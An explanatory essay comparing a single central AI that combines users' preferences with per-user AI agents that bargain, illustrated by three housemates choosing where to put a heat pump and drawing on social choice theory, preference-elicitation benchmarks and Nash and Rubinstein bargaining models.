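# Central AI versus negotiating AI agents in decisions for many users

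## Two ways for AI agents to decide for a group

Some decisions bind several people. Flatmates share one thermostat setting, a team meets at one time, and a street either allows late parties or bans them. People settle these decisions by talking, voting, paying one another or following a rule someone else made. AI systems could take over much of this work in two ways. A *central AI* is a single system that collects or infers all the users' preferences and decides for them. A *user's agent* is an AI that acts for one person and bargains with the other users' agents, and the group's decision stands only if every party accepts it.

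Most AI assistants fit neither description, because developers built them to serve one person. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace this to training. The example conversations normally contain a single "user", and later training on human ratings usually combines everyone's preferences into one score. When several people write to such a model, the software puts their messages into a single user's turn, labelled by name, and the model has to work out from the labels who wants what.

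Small versions of both arrangements have appeared. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot in which friends or co-workers could plan and make decisions in one conversation with a shared ChatGPT. People still made the decisions, and according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* (2026), nobody has been able to start a new group chat since July 9, 2026. Agents that speak for one person to another are more common. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists several, including Pine AI, which argues with phone companies and other firms over a customer's bills, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses to ask about prices. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents acted for both buyers and sellers, trading on behalf of the company's San Francisco employees in an office marketplace for one week.

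### A heat pump for three people

In this example, Ana, Ben and Chloe share a house and are thinking of buying one heat pump. They have to choose where to put it. Dev lives next door. The figures below show each person's monthly gain or loss in euros compared with having no pump.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: in the yard, by Chloe's window | 60 | 10 | -20 | 0 |
| Y: against Dev's wall | 24 | 12 | 8 | -30 |
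| Z: a smaller pump on the roof | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Economists use the word *utility* for a number that measures how good an outcome is for a person. The table uses euros as a convenient unit because people can add them up and transfer them, but it doesn't adjust for ten euros a month mattering more to a poor tenant than to a rich one. Every figure is relative to the *baseline*, which is what happens and what each person gets without an agreement. In this house, the baseline is no pump and zero euros for everybody.

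An option brings a *joint gain* if it leaves every party better off than the baseline. Y and Z both do this for Ana, Ben and Chloe. X does not, because Chloe would lose 20 euros a month, but Ana would gain a lot from X and could give Chloe some of that money, which is called a *payment*. The *surplus* is the parties' total gain over the baseline, which is 30 euros a month for Z.

Dev, the neighbour, is an *outsider*, someone who is affected by the decision but is not a party to it. The 30 euros that Dev would lose under Y are an *externality*, a cost or benefit that a decision brings to an outsider. Y is therefore a joint gain for the three people in the house, but it harms Dev.

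The last term is *mechanism*, a rule that turns what people or their agents report into a decision and, where money changes hands, into payments. Majority votes and auctions are both mechanisms. The choice of mechanism matters in this house because different reasonable rules lead to X, Y or Z from the same twelve numbers.

In practice, nobody would start with the twelve numbers. Ana has some idea what lower heating bills are worth to her, and Chloe can guess how badly she would sleep next to the pump, but neither knows how strongly the other feels, and both might exaggerate. Any arrangement has to get this information from people before it can reach a sensible decision.

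### A central AI

A central AI begins by finding out what each person wants. It may ask them, or infer it from their messages and past choices. It then scores every option by combining the users' utilities, and it picks the option with the best score. Yang and colleagues write the task as a formula: choose the action *a* that makes

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

as large as possible, among the actions that the rules allow. Uᵢ(a) is the utility of user *i* if the AI takes action *a*, and wᵢ is the weight that user *i* carries. The weights come from outside, so that a company might give its director more weight than an intern and a household might treat everyone alike. The rules can forbid the AI to grant a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting one, and they limit whose private information it may show to whom.

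In one test by Yang and colleagues, an AI schedules a meeting. Everyone counts equally, each person tells the AI in a private session when they are free, and the AI has to find a time that every required person can make. They fixed the weights and rules in advance for all their tests, and leave for future work the harder problem of combining preferences when the right weights are open to dispute.

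In the shared house, a central AI would question Ana, Ben and Chloe, and also Dev if its instructions include outsiders. It would then compare the three options and choose one, and nobody in the house could veto its choice. If Chloe objected to a pump by her window, the AI would count her objection as a loss of 20 euros and weigh it against Ana's 60. She would have to take any complaint about the outcome to whoever runs the AI.

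In *Max*, Edward Parson (2020), a professor of environmental law at UCLA, applies the idea to a whole economy, asking whether an AI named Max could run it better than markets do. He assumes that Max has all the computing power it needs, but not that it has the data, which he regards as the weakest point.

He argues for Max on the grounds that markets serve human welfare only indirectly, since buyers and sellers look after themselves and one has to trust that good results emerge. Max would pursue welfare directly, across the whole economy at once. It could therefore count the external effects that traders ignore, which would change the price of fossil fuels and water and the salaries of nurses and teachers. It could also eliminate much of the profit that firms earn from market power, and the effort they waste on getting it.

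In Parson's scenario, people still choose what to wear and where to go on holiday instead of being told by Max. He says he prefers this partly because he dislikes taking such orders and other people often get his preferences wrong, but he also thinks Max would need to watch free choices to learn what people like. He rejects "Quantity Max", the version closest to old-style planning, which would assign every firm its supplies and production quota. Managers would have information that Max lacked and could exploit this to cut quality or skim off supplies, and more computing power would not fix the problem. The version he finds most promising lets people trade and then corrects the prices.

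So Parson's favourite Max is gentler than a central AI that picks the spot for the pump. But his objection to quotas is weaker for a house than for an economy, because a pump stays where the installer puts it and no manager with private aims runs it afterwards. His argument for looking at the whole does apply to a house. An AI that weighs all gains and losses together can take account of Dev's loss under option Y, if someone has told it to count Dev.

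Parson considers who gives such instructions to be among the hardest questions that Max raises. In his sketch, each person has an assistant called Mini-Max, which learns what is good for that person and passes on to Max only the part that concerns the economy. Max adds everybody's welfare together, and a legislature or a jury of citizens sets a few of the weights, such as how much extra the welfare of the worst-off should count. Mini-Max resembles a user's agent, but it only reports to Max; it does not bargain and cannot reject Max's decision.

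Instead of a veto, Parson offers explanations, independent review, and correction or compensation where Max gets something wrong. He worries about capture, because anyone who could bias Max's goal even slightly would have unprecedented power, and Max's apparent neutrality might hide the bias. He began the exercise agnostic about whether Max would be good for people and ended it thinking that it could go either way. He wants the idea taken seriously but doesn't recommend it. He suggests that Max might start small, in communities whose members opt in and let an early version manage the trade among them.

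### An agent for every user

When users have their own agents, each person first tells their agent what they want, what they would settle for and what it must keep private. The agents then make one another offers. Li and Shi describe the awkward position of such an agent, which talks with the person it serves and, separately, with another party who never sees those instructions and may push for more than that person wants to give. In their example, an agent sells a used car for an owner who asks $15,000 but would take $12,000, and the buyer opens by asking for the lowest acceptable price.

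Successful bargaining produces an agreement, which may include payments. Any party can refuse, and then everyone returns to the baseline. Chloe's agent would turn down option X unless someone compensated her, which Ana's agent might well offer to do. Dev has no agent in the negotiation unless the rules provide for one.

In the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier makes the general case for deciding things this way. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. Some pollution might continue, but the neighbour would be paid enough to prefer the deal to a complete ban. Such deals are rare because of *transaction costs*: somebody has to find everyone concerned, negotiate terms with them and make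 sure they all keep to the terms. Where that is too much trouble, governments fall back on blunt rules. Krier adds Friedrich Hayek's older argument that a planner cannot know what people on the spot know.

He claims that AI agents could make these costs small enough for the deals to happen. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) similarly think that agents that search, negotiate and buy for people could dramatically reduce transaction costs in consumer markets.

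Krier's examples show how fine-grained the bargaining might become. The parents of a child with asthma have their agent set a high price for diesel trucks to enter their street. A delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour and takes the cheaper route. If a neighbour goes into labour and needs the fastest way to the hospital, the agents drop the price to zero or below. In another example, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building has to find a price that every homeowner will accept, and if that price is too high, the building does not go up. One owner could hold out for a very large sum, so Krier proposes a "bargaining club". Each homeowner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

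Making bargaining easier does not settle who has to pay whom. That depends on the baseline, which Krier calls the "default position" and regards as a constitutional choice. Talking to Benzell and Fradkin in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, a podcast on the economics of AI, he gave the example of an existing rule that parties end at eleven. Before eleven, a neighbour who wants quiet has to pay the host to stop, and after eleven the host has to pay the neighbour for permission to go on. The same applies to the heat pump. If the lease already allowed Ana to put the pump by Chloe's window, option X would go ahead without a deal, and Chloe would have to offer Ana something to change her mind. Krier would start from people's current legal rights and leave changes to democratic politics, though he admits that politics is slow and that interest groups often capture it.

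Krier would also keep a smaller state, which he calls a "framework guarantor", to set and enforce the rules. It defines property rights and criminal law, and it runs the courts, since a trucking company may agree to a clean-air fee and then refuse to pay. Bargaining can't stop someone who intends to release a pathogen, so Krier makes preventing such attacks the state's first duty.

He also would not settle every remaining question by willingness to pay. He says each person should have an equal vote, regardless of wealth, on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. This is hard to reconcile with his own example of the developer, who pays homeowners to consent to a change in their neighbourhood's character. He does not say how a community would decide which questions can be settled by payment.

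Krier expects people to begin with minor matters such as the office thermostat, the shared facilities of an apartment block, and household chores. A heat pump for three people is a matter of this kind. He hopes people will move on from there to city planning, but he told Benzell and Fradkin that the essay was mostly aspirational and that he had not really thought about timelines.

Making bargaining easier may also not be enough at the larger scale. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) examines a proposal to give each worker an AI agent that bargains with the employer, and concludes that it would leave one externality of automation untouched. Each agent deals with its worker's own firm, but the externality is an effect that one firm has on others. The firms could try to make a pact among themselves, but each would gain by breaking it, even if negotiating took no time or money. The difficulty is milder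 in the shared house, where there are three parties, any of them can stop the purchase, and only Dev is not part of the negotiation.

At the extreme, the two arrangements become hard to tell apart. Benzell asked Krier about the video game *Helldivers 2*, in which citizens fill in a questionnaire about their preferences and an algorithm works out the best policy for all of them. Benzell suggested that bargaining by agents could end up like this, but the game is equally a caricature of a central AI. Krier agreed that it was undesirable and said that people should choose consciously where to use an agent and where to act for themselves. An agent that guesses what Chloe wants and instantly closes a deal gives her hardly more say than a central AI would. She still has the right to refuse, but she can use it only if the agent consults her before it accepts a deal.

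## How a central AI learns and combines preferences

A central AI has to fill in a table like the one for Ana, Ben and Chloe, then apply a rule that turns the table into a choice. The AI can make factual errors when filling in the table, but reasonable people also disagree about which rule it should use, because that depends partly on values.

### Finding out what each person wants

The obvious way to learn people's preferences is to ask them, which works if they know what they prefer, but often they don't. For example, Chloe may have no opinion about a pump's noise rating until someone plays her a recording.

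In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) studied this problem in shopping. They had 25 people imagine buying a sweater with the help of an AI agent, and asked them about ten features, such as neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference right away or first ask for examples or a technical explanation. All 25 needed such help with at least one feature. They went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples, and in 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation.

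The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark that tests AI models on simulated shoppers. Each shopper has a target garment, film or book that a real person bought or rated highly, but at first knows only a few of the features that matter. The AI has five turns of conversation to bring out the rest, then recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the right item 94.3% of the time when it had their full preferences from the start, and 27.6% when it had to discover them in conversation. In conversation, the best result for any of the five models in any product category was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothing.

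All five models, since overtaken by newer ones, were good at searching. In conversation, they asked questions and showed examples, but none explained a technical feature without being asked, so the shoppers never formed a view on those features. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something they had already said. CoShop is also a fairly easy test, since its shoppers need only one suitable example or explanation to form a preference and never change their minds. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, adds preferences that people would be unlikely to have without prompting and preferences that no available product can meet.

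CoShop pairs each AI with only one shopper. In a shared house, the same weakness would hurt some people more than others. If Ana knows a lot about heat pumps and Chloe knows nothing, the AI will learn all of Ana's wishes and only some of Chloe's. Its table might then never include the 20 euros that Chloe would lose under option X.

A central AI could also learn from what people do. *Aggregation*, a chapter in an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, gives the example of a smart pantry that records someone taking Doritos whenever there are any and infers that they prefer Doritos. That person may want to eat better but keep giving in to habit. Tiredness also distorts behaviour. Doctors, for example, prescribe differently late in the day. Past behaviour also tells the AI little about things people haven't tried, such as sleeping next to a heat pump, which nobody in the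 house has done. In CoShop, Saracay and colleagues gave two models the shopper's rating history and found no significant benefit. Both models' listed scores were worse with the history than without it.

A third method is to predict a person's opinion of one thing from what they have written about another. For example, Google DeepMind researchers built the *Habermas Machine* to help groups find common ground. They trained it to read a short paragraph of someone's views and predict how that person would rank statements they had never seen (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*).

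Such predictions can be wrong more often for some people than for others. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that a model may misread people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. Those people would then have less influence even if the AI counted everybody's predicted preferences equally. They suggest showing people the predictions and letting them make corrections, or having the AI ask a follow-up question when it is unsure. Training data also affects accuracy. A small, dated model trained on people's actual rankings predicted better than a large general-purpose one.

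### One model and several people

Even if everyone states exactly what they want, a central AI has to remember who said what. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on this, using simulated office workers.

In one test, an AI received conflicting instructions from colleagues and had to follow the person with more authority and carry out the instruction correctly. For example, a chief executive might want to stop work on a product while an engineer wanted to continue. Conflict lowered accuracy for nearly all the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. The researchers also tried giving the most authority to people with junior job titles and told the models that titles did not count. Three of the four models tested handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points. It had apparently been giving some weight to seniority without being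 told to, which is worrying in a system that is supposed to use the weights people give it.

In another test, the AI guarded confidential records such as salaries. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 out of 100 over ten rounds of conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely leaked anything, but it scored only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information.

Scheduling a meeting was the hardest task, and the best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time. To find out why, Yang and colleagues reran the task on four models with a single organiser who answered for everybody from their calendars. The participants and their constraints stayed the same, but success rose by 15 to 32 points. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when people gave their availability at the start. So finding a time was fairly easy for these models, and much of the difficulty came from dealing with several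 people at once. The exact success rates are less reliable, because they fell by up to 28 points when a weaker model played the participants.

All of these tasks have a right answer. The heat pump has none until somebody chooses a rule for combining preferences.

### Combining rankings

Suppose the AI has learned everyone's preferences correctly. The simplest information it could use is each person's ranking of the options. Ana ranks X first, then Y, then Z. Ben ranks Y first and is indifferent between X and Z. Chloe ranks Z first, then Y, then X. If each votes for their favourite, the three options tie. If they vote on the options two at a time, Ben and Chloe prefer Y to X, and Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, so majority rule chooses Y.

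Majorities don't always give such a clear answer. If Ben liked Z better than X, and Chloe disliked Y even more than X, majorities would prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, a cycle known as the *Condorcet paradox*. Whatever the AI chose, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He asked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets these conditions:

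- It works for any combination of individual rankings and always gives a consistent order, so that if the group ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it ranks X above Z.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X against Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y, and not on where they put Z.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always follows.

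*Arrow's theorem* is that no rule meets all of these conditions when there are at least three options and at least two people.

In practice, people give up one of the conditions, usually the one about Z, as the Borda count does. With three options, it gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Y gets 4 points in the house, and X and Z get 2.5 each if tied options share their points. If Ana then comes to prefer Z to Y, and Ben and Chloe both move Z to last place, X and Y tie on 4 points, although nobody has changed how they rank X against Y. The Borda count does satisfy a weaker condition, described in *Aggregation*, that also takes into account how many options each person places between X and Y.

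For a household, a more serious drawback of rankings is that they don't show how much each person cares. Ben's preference for Y over X is worth 2 euros a month, while Ana's preference for X over Y is worth 36 euros. In a vote between X and Y, Ben's vote cancels Ana's, so Chloe's vote decides the result.

### Adding up, or helping the worst-off

The weighted sum that Yang and colleagues use to describe a central AI takes strength of preference into account. With equal weights, the AI adds up each row of the table. Under a rule often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the AI would instead compare the worst-off person under each option and pick the option where that person does best.

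| Option | Sum for Ana, Ben and Chloe | Lowest individual figure |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | -20 (Chloe) |
| Y | 44 | 8 (Chloe) |
| Z | 30 | 10 (all three) |

The sum picks X, which leaves Chloe 20 euros a month worse off than with no pump. Ana gains a lot under X, but that doesn't help Chloe unless Ana shares the gain, which the sum doesn't require. The worst-off rule picks Z, which gives Chloe only 2 euros more than Y and costs Ana 14 and Ben 2. It would still pick Z if the move from Y cost Ana a thousand. Other rules make less extreme trade-offs, including the Nash product from bargaining theory, which multiplies people's gains together.

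The best-known argument for adding up is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns choices between gambles, such as a pump that may or may not turn out to be noisy. Harsanyi had three premises:

- Each person chooses consistently among gambles, in the sense that they always prefer the one with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.
- The group, or whoever decides for it, is consistent in the same sense.
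- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

These premises imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. By the premise about indifference, the group's utility for a gamble can depend only on the individuals' utilities for it. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the midpoint of their utilities for those outcomes, and the consistency premises require the same for the group. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, always turns midpoints into midpoints, which rules out taking the minimum or multiplying. If the group also adopts a person's preference whenever everyone else is indifferent, the weights can all be positive.

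Critics have mostly attacked the idea that a group should be consistent in this way. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond made an objection that applies to the shared house. Suppose Ana and Ben would benefit equally from the one spare room. An equally weighted sum gives the same score to Ana getting it, Ben getting it and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer because both get a chance. Anyone who agrees has to reject Harsanyi's premise about the group, and with it his case for the sum.

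Someone who accepts all the premises still has to find the weights. The utilities in the theorem represent a person's choices among gambles, and their unit is arbitrary, as it is for degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we multiply all of Chloe's figures by 1.25, she still ranks the options in the same order and accepts the same gambles. But the total for X falls to 45 and the total for Y rises to 46, so Y now has the highest total. If we multiply her original figures by ten, Z has the highest total, with 120 against 116 for Y. Chloe's choices would be the same on each of these scales, so we can't use them to work out which scale is right. To add her figures to Ana's, someone has to judge how much a gain for Chloe matters compared with a gain for Ana, which economists call an *interpersonal comparison of utility*.

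The worst-off rule also needs such comparisons, since it has to identify who is worst off. If we double Chloe's original figures, the rule selects Y instead of Z, because the lowest figure under Y becomes Ben's 12 while the lowest under Z is still 10.

Putting everyone on a scale from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best still involves a judgement about how to compare people. In the house, Y would win on this scale with about 2.2 points against 1 each for X and Z. But the scale oddly counts the 2 euros between Ben's best and worst options as much as the 50 euros between Ana's. Measuring everything in euros assumes that a euro matters equally to everybody, but at least that assumption is visible.

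### Systems that write a statement

The heat pump example assumed three options, but a central AI could propose others, such as a spot in the yard further from Chloe's window. When people disagree about something like the voting age, there is no list of options to begin with, so the AI has to write them. The Habermas Machine does this, and much of the later research builds on it.

People in a small group, typically of five, each write down their opinion in private. One language model drafts many candidate statements for the group, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election and returns the winners, which the members then rank themselves. They write criticisms of the top statement, and the system produces revised versions for another vote. The simulated election and the members' votes both use the Schulze method, which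 compares statements in pairs and can find a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The designers used rankings instead of adding up scores. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues explain that a sum requires weighing the strength of one person's preference against another's, which they consider questionable, and that it might also reward people who exaggerate. The designers of a 2022 predecessor did use scores, and tried both an equally weighted sum and a rule based only on the most dissatisfied participant.

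The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one participant acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. The others preferred the machine's version 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators who had some training and could earn a bonus. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the statement revised in response to criticism over the original 64% to 68% of the time. Tessler and colleagues also found that members' views moved closer together, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions.

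*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) produces a short list of statements instead of a single statement, and each one represents an equal share of the population. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. By the paper's definition, the list is fair if no group of 20 or more is overlooked. A group is overlooked if its members all rate their assigned statements below a certain level but would all rate some other possible statement at or above it. The researchers proved that their procedure always finds a fair list if the AI predicts ratings perfectly and can always write the best statement for a given group. They then tested it with a real, imperfect model on abortion policy. Of 100 US residents, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

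Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, worked out what happens when the predictions are wrong. If the AI can misjudge a person's rating by one level, the guarantee loosens by two levels, and no procedure can do better. Their system beat four simpler methods on three sets of drug reviews and one set of residents' suggestions for Bowling Green, Kentucky. But GPT-4o estimated how satisfied the reviewers and residents would be, and nobody asked them. It used a different method from the one inside the system, and the two methods' estimates of the same people's ratings correlated only weakly. At least one method must often be wrong, so this is much weaker evidence than the abortion survey.

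In the Habermas Machine's small groups, minority views influenced the first statement in proportion to the minority's size, and the revised statement by more than that. Minorities may do less well in large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had AI models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented people who considered their own view a minority one less well than it represented the rest. Some evidence suggests that the method of combining views also matters. Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Agents*, cite a comparison in which AI mediation could favour marginalised groups, while aggregating votes tended to raise total utility, though the comparison included only one voting rule.

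In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) criticize the Schulze method for leaving minorities unprotected. Suppose the AI drafts 99 neutral statements that everyone considers interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the method selects it. They propose giving every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the people could block a statement if its members all preferred more than 70% of the possible statements to it.

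The same rule works for the house if we add "no pump" as a fourth option. Chloe is a third of the household, so she can block any option if she prefers more than two-thirds of the options to it. She prefers Y, Z and no pump to X. That is three-quarters of the options, so she can block X. Ana can block "no pump" in the same way. This leaves Y and Z, which are also the two options that bring a joint gain. On simulated preferences, Chooi and colleagues found that the Schulze method could choose statements that were far from meeting their standard. Language models asked to write a common-ground statement came close to meeting it, but did significantly worse if they were poorly matched to the population.

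*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies the worst-off rule to text, searching for the statement that best suits the least satisfied participant. It mainly measures satisfaction by how predictable the statement is to a language model given that participant's opinion. This is easy to compute, but a person can find a statement predictable and still object to it.

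Approval is also a limited measure. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out that the Habermas Machine's tests cannot distinguish a group that has found common ground through reasoning from one that has been given wording vague enough for everyone to accept. Ana, Ben and Chloe could all endorse the statement that the pump should go where it bothers people least without agreeing on a location. Tessler and colleagues worry that larger groups would get short, bland statements of this kind. For 1,000 residents, they propose 100 virtual tables of ten people. The machine would look for agreement at each table, then between the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally between the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level.

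People would still have to spend a lot of time on this. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them, which brings back the idea of an agent for every user.

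## How users' agents bargain to a joint gain

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each hand the heat pump decision to an agent. The agents have to learn what their users want, establish what happens if the talks fail, exchange offers until one suits everybody, and make sure people keep to the deal.

### From instructions to a binding deal

In Project Deal, an office marketplace that Anthropic ran, Claude interviewed 69 participants to get instructions for their agents. It asked what they would sell, what they hoped to buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to negotiate, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026). The agents then bargained without human input. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that they completed 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in a week.

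When a deal covers several issues, an agent also needs to know how much each one matters. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) tests language models in negotiations over five issues, and each model gets a private score for every option. One sample negotiator can earn 44 points on noise and environmental controls, 26 on changes to the workforce, and at most 10 on each of the other three issues, so it can give way more easily on those three.

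The agent then needs the baseline to know which offers to refuse. Negotiators call this the *BATNA*, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark of negotiating agents, defines it as the most a party could get outside the talks, and adds that someone who would do equally well either way may prefer to walk away, since a deal takes effort and carries risk. An offer that left Chloe with exactly zero would therefore probably fail.

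When two agents negotiate, they usually take turns: one proposes a deal, and the other accepts it, makes a counter-offer or ends the talks. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes these *alternating offers* as the standard procedure for two parties. Larger groups need extra rules about who proposes when. They may also settle a negotiation piece by piece, with each commitment binding as soon as someone makes it. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, built games of this kind, some from a climate negotiation exercise, and found that no method of play was best in every game.

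If Chloe accepts a pump by her window in return for monthly payments, Ana could stop paying once the pump is in place. Economists call this a *hold-up problem*. Chloe's agent should insist on a legally enforceable contract or automatic payments before installation.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Usually, many deals would leave everyone better off. In the house, Y and Z both would, and payments make many more such deals possible. For example, Ana could pay Chloe 21 euros a month to accept X, leaving Ana with 39, Ben with 10 and Chloe with 1.

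The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational people who are equally good at bargaining and know each other's preferences. They can choose any available outcome or a lottery between outcomes. He assumed that their agreement would meet these conditions:

- They do not settle on an outcome if another one is better for both.
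- If their situations are exactly symmetrical, they gain equally.
- The units in which we measure each person's utility make no difference.
- If some outcomes become unavailable but the agreed one does not, they still agree on it.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the outcome that makes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

as large as possible, among those that leave neither person below the baseline. Here u₁ and u₂ are the two people's utilities from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the baseline. This expression is the *Nash product*, and the outcome that maximises it is the *Nash bargaining solution*.

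The proof starts by rescaling each person's utility so that the outcome with the largest product gives both a gain of 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that outcome, and otherwise a gain of 1 each, would have a product above 1, but the largest product is 1. Next, we add imaginary outcomes to make a larger, symmetrical set in which the gains never add up to more than 2. The first two conditions imply that the two people would choose a gain of 1 each from this set. The last condition implies that they would still choose it after we remove the imaginary outcomes. The condition about units lets us undo the rescaling without changing the agreement.

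*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that the first condition can be replaced by the requirement that both people do better than at the baseline. This requirement suits bargaining between agents, because their users can refuse any deal that is worse than the baseline.

The last condition is the most disputed. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky dropped it and proposed a different solution that gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have achieved. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* notes that researchers in automated negotiation use both solutions to measure fairness.

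Nash's conditions also work for larger groups, with everybody's gains multiplied together. If the people in the house can't make payments, X is out because Chloe would lose 20 euros. The products for the other two options are:

- Y: 24 × 12 × 8 = 2,304
- Z: 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

So the agents should choose Y, although it harms Dev, whose loss is not counted in the product. Lotteries don't change the result. For instance, a one-in-ten chance of X and otherwise Y would lower the product to about 1,694, because the risk to Chloe outweighs Ana's gain.

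If we multiply all of Chloe's figures by ten, both products grow tenfold and Y still has the larger one. The same change made a central AI that adds up utilities switch to Z. The Nash product therefore doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, but it also can't give Chloe extra weight if she needs the gain more than Ana does.

### Adding payments

Payments make X possible again, because Ana can now compensate Chloe. X has the largest total gain, at 50 euros a month. The product of several numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the Nash solution is to choose X and share the 50 euros equally.

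| | Gain or loss from X | Payment | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | pays 43.33 | 16.67 |
| Ben | 10 | receives 6.67 | 16.67 |
| Chloe | -20 | receives 36.67 | 16.67 |

Ben receives money even though the pump already benefits him, because his agreement is as necessary as Chloe's and, under Nash's assumptions, all three are equally skilled at bargaining.

Allowing payments raises the total and leaves Ben and Chloe better off, but Ana gains less than the 24 euros she would get under Y without payments. Her agent might therefore argue for excluding payments. The formula can't settle that argument, because someone has to decide which deals are available before anyone can compare their products.

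The equal split also assumes that each person's utility from money is roughly proportional to the amount, at least for sums of this size. Nash made the same assumption when he concluded that bargainers who can use money should make equal profits. If paying 43.33 euros a month would strain Ana's budget, the euros in the table don't measure her utility well.

### Making offers in turn

Nash's conditions describe an agreement but not how people reach it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), he noted that one could also model the negotiation and work out what agreement it leads to. The best-known model of this kind is in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), where two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie, with no limit on the number of offers.

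Leave Ben out for a moment and suppose that Ana and Chloe are dividing the 40 euros that X would bring the two of them. Each refusal delays the deal, and a deal one round later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is a number a little below 1. Let x be the share that goes to whoever is making the offer. The other person could refuse and make the next offer, which would bring them x one round later, worth δx now. They will accept δx but nothing less. The proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest, so

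x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

If each round of delay reduces the value by 10%, Ana gets 21.05 euros by going first and Chloe gets 18.95. If the reduction is 1%, they get 20.10 and 19.90. As the loss per round shrinks towards zero, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches the Nash solution of 20 each. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved a similar result for bargainers who hurry because the talks might break down rather than because they dislike waiting.

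But a less patient bargainer gets a smaller share. If Chloe discounts the future at twice Ana's rate, her share approaches a third as the rounds get shorter. Rubinstein also considered bargainers who pay a fixed fee for every round. If Ana goes first and her fee is lower than Chloe's, Ana gets the whole surplus, however small the difference in fees. This could matter for AI agents, whose running costs resemble such a fee, although real agents are unlikely to reason as perfectly as the model assumes.

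Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that an offer from elsewhere makes no difference unless it beats what the person would get by bargaining. If Chloe could gain 12 euros by leaving the talks, she would still get about 20 by staying, because her threat to leave would not be credible. If she could gain 25 by leaving, Ana would have to give her 25 and keep 15.

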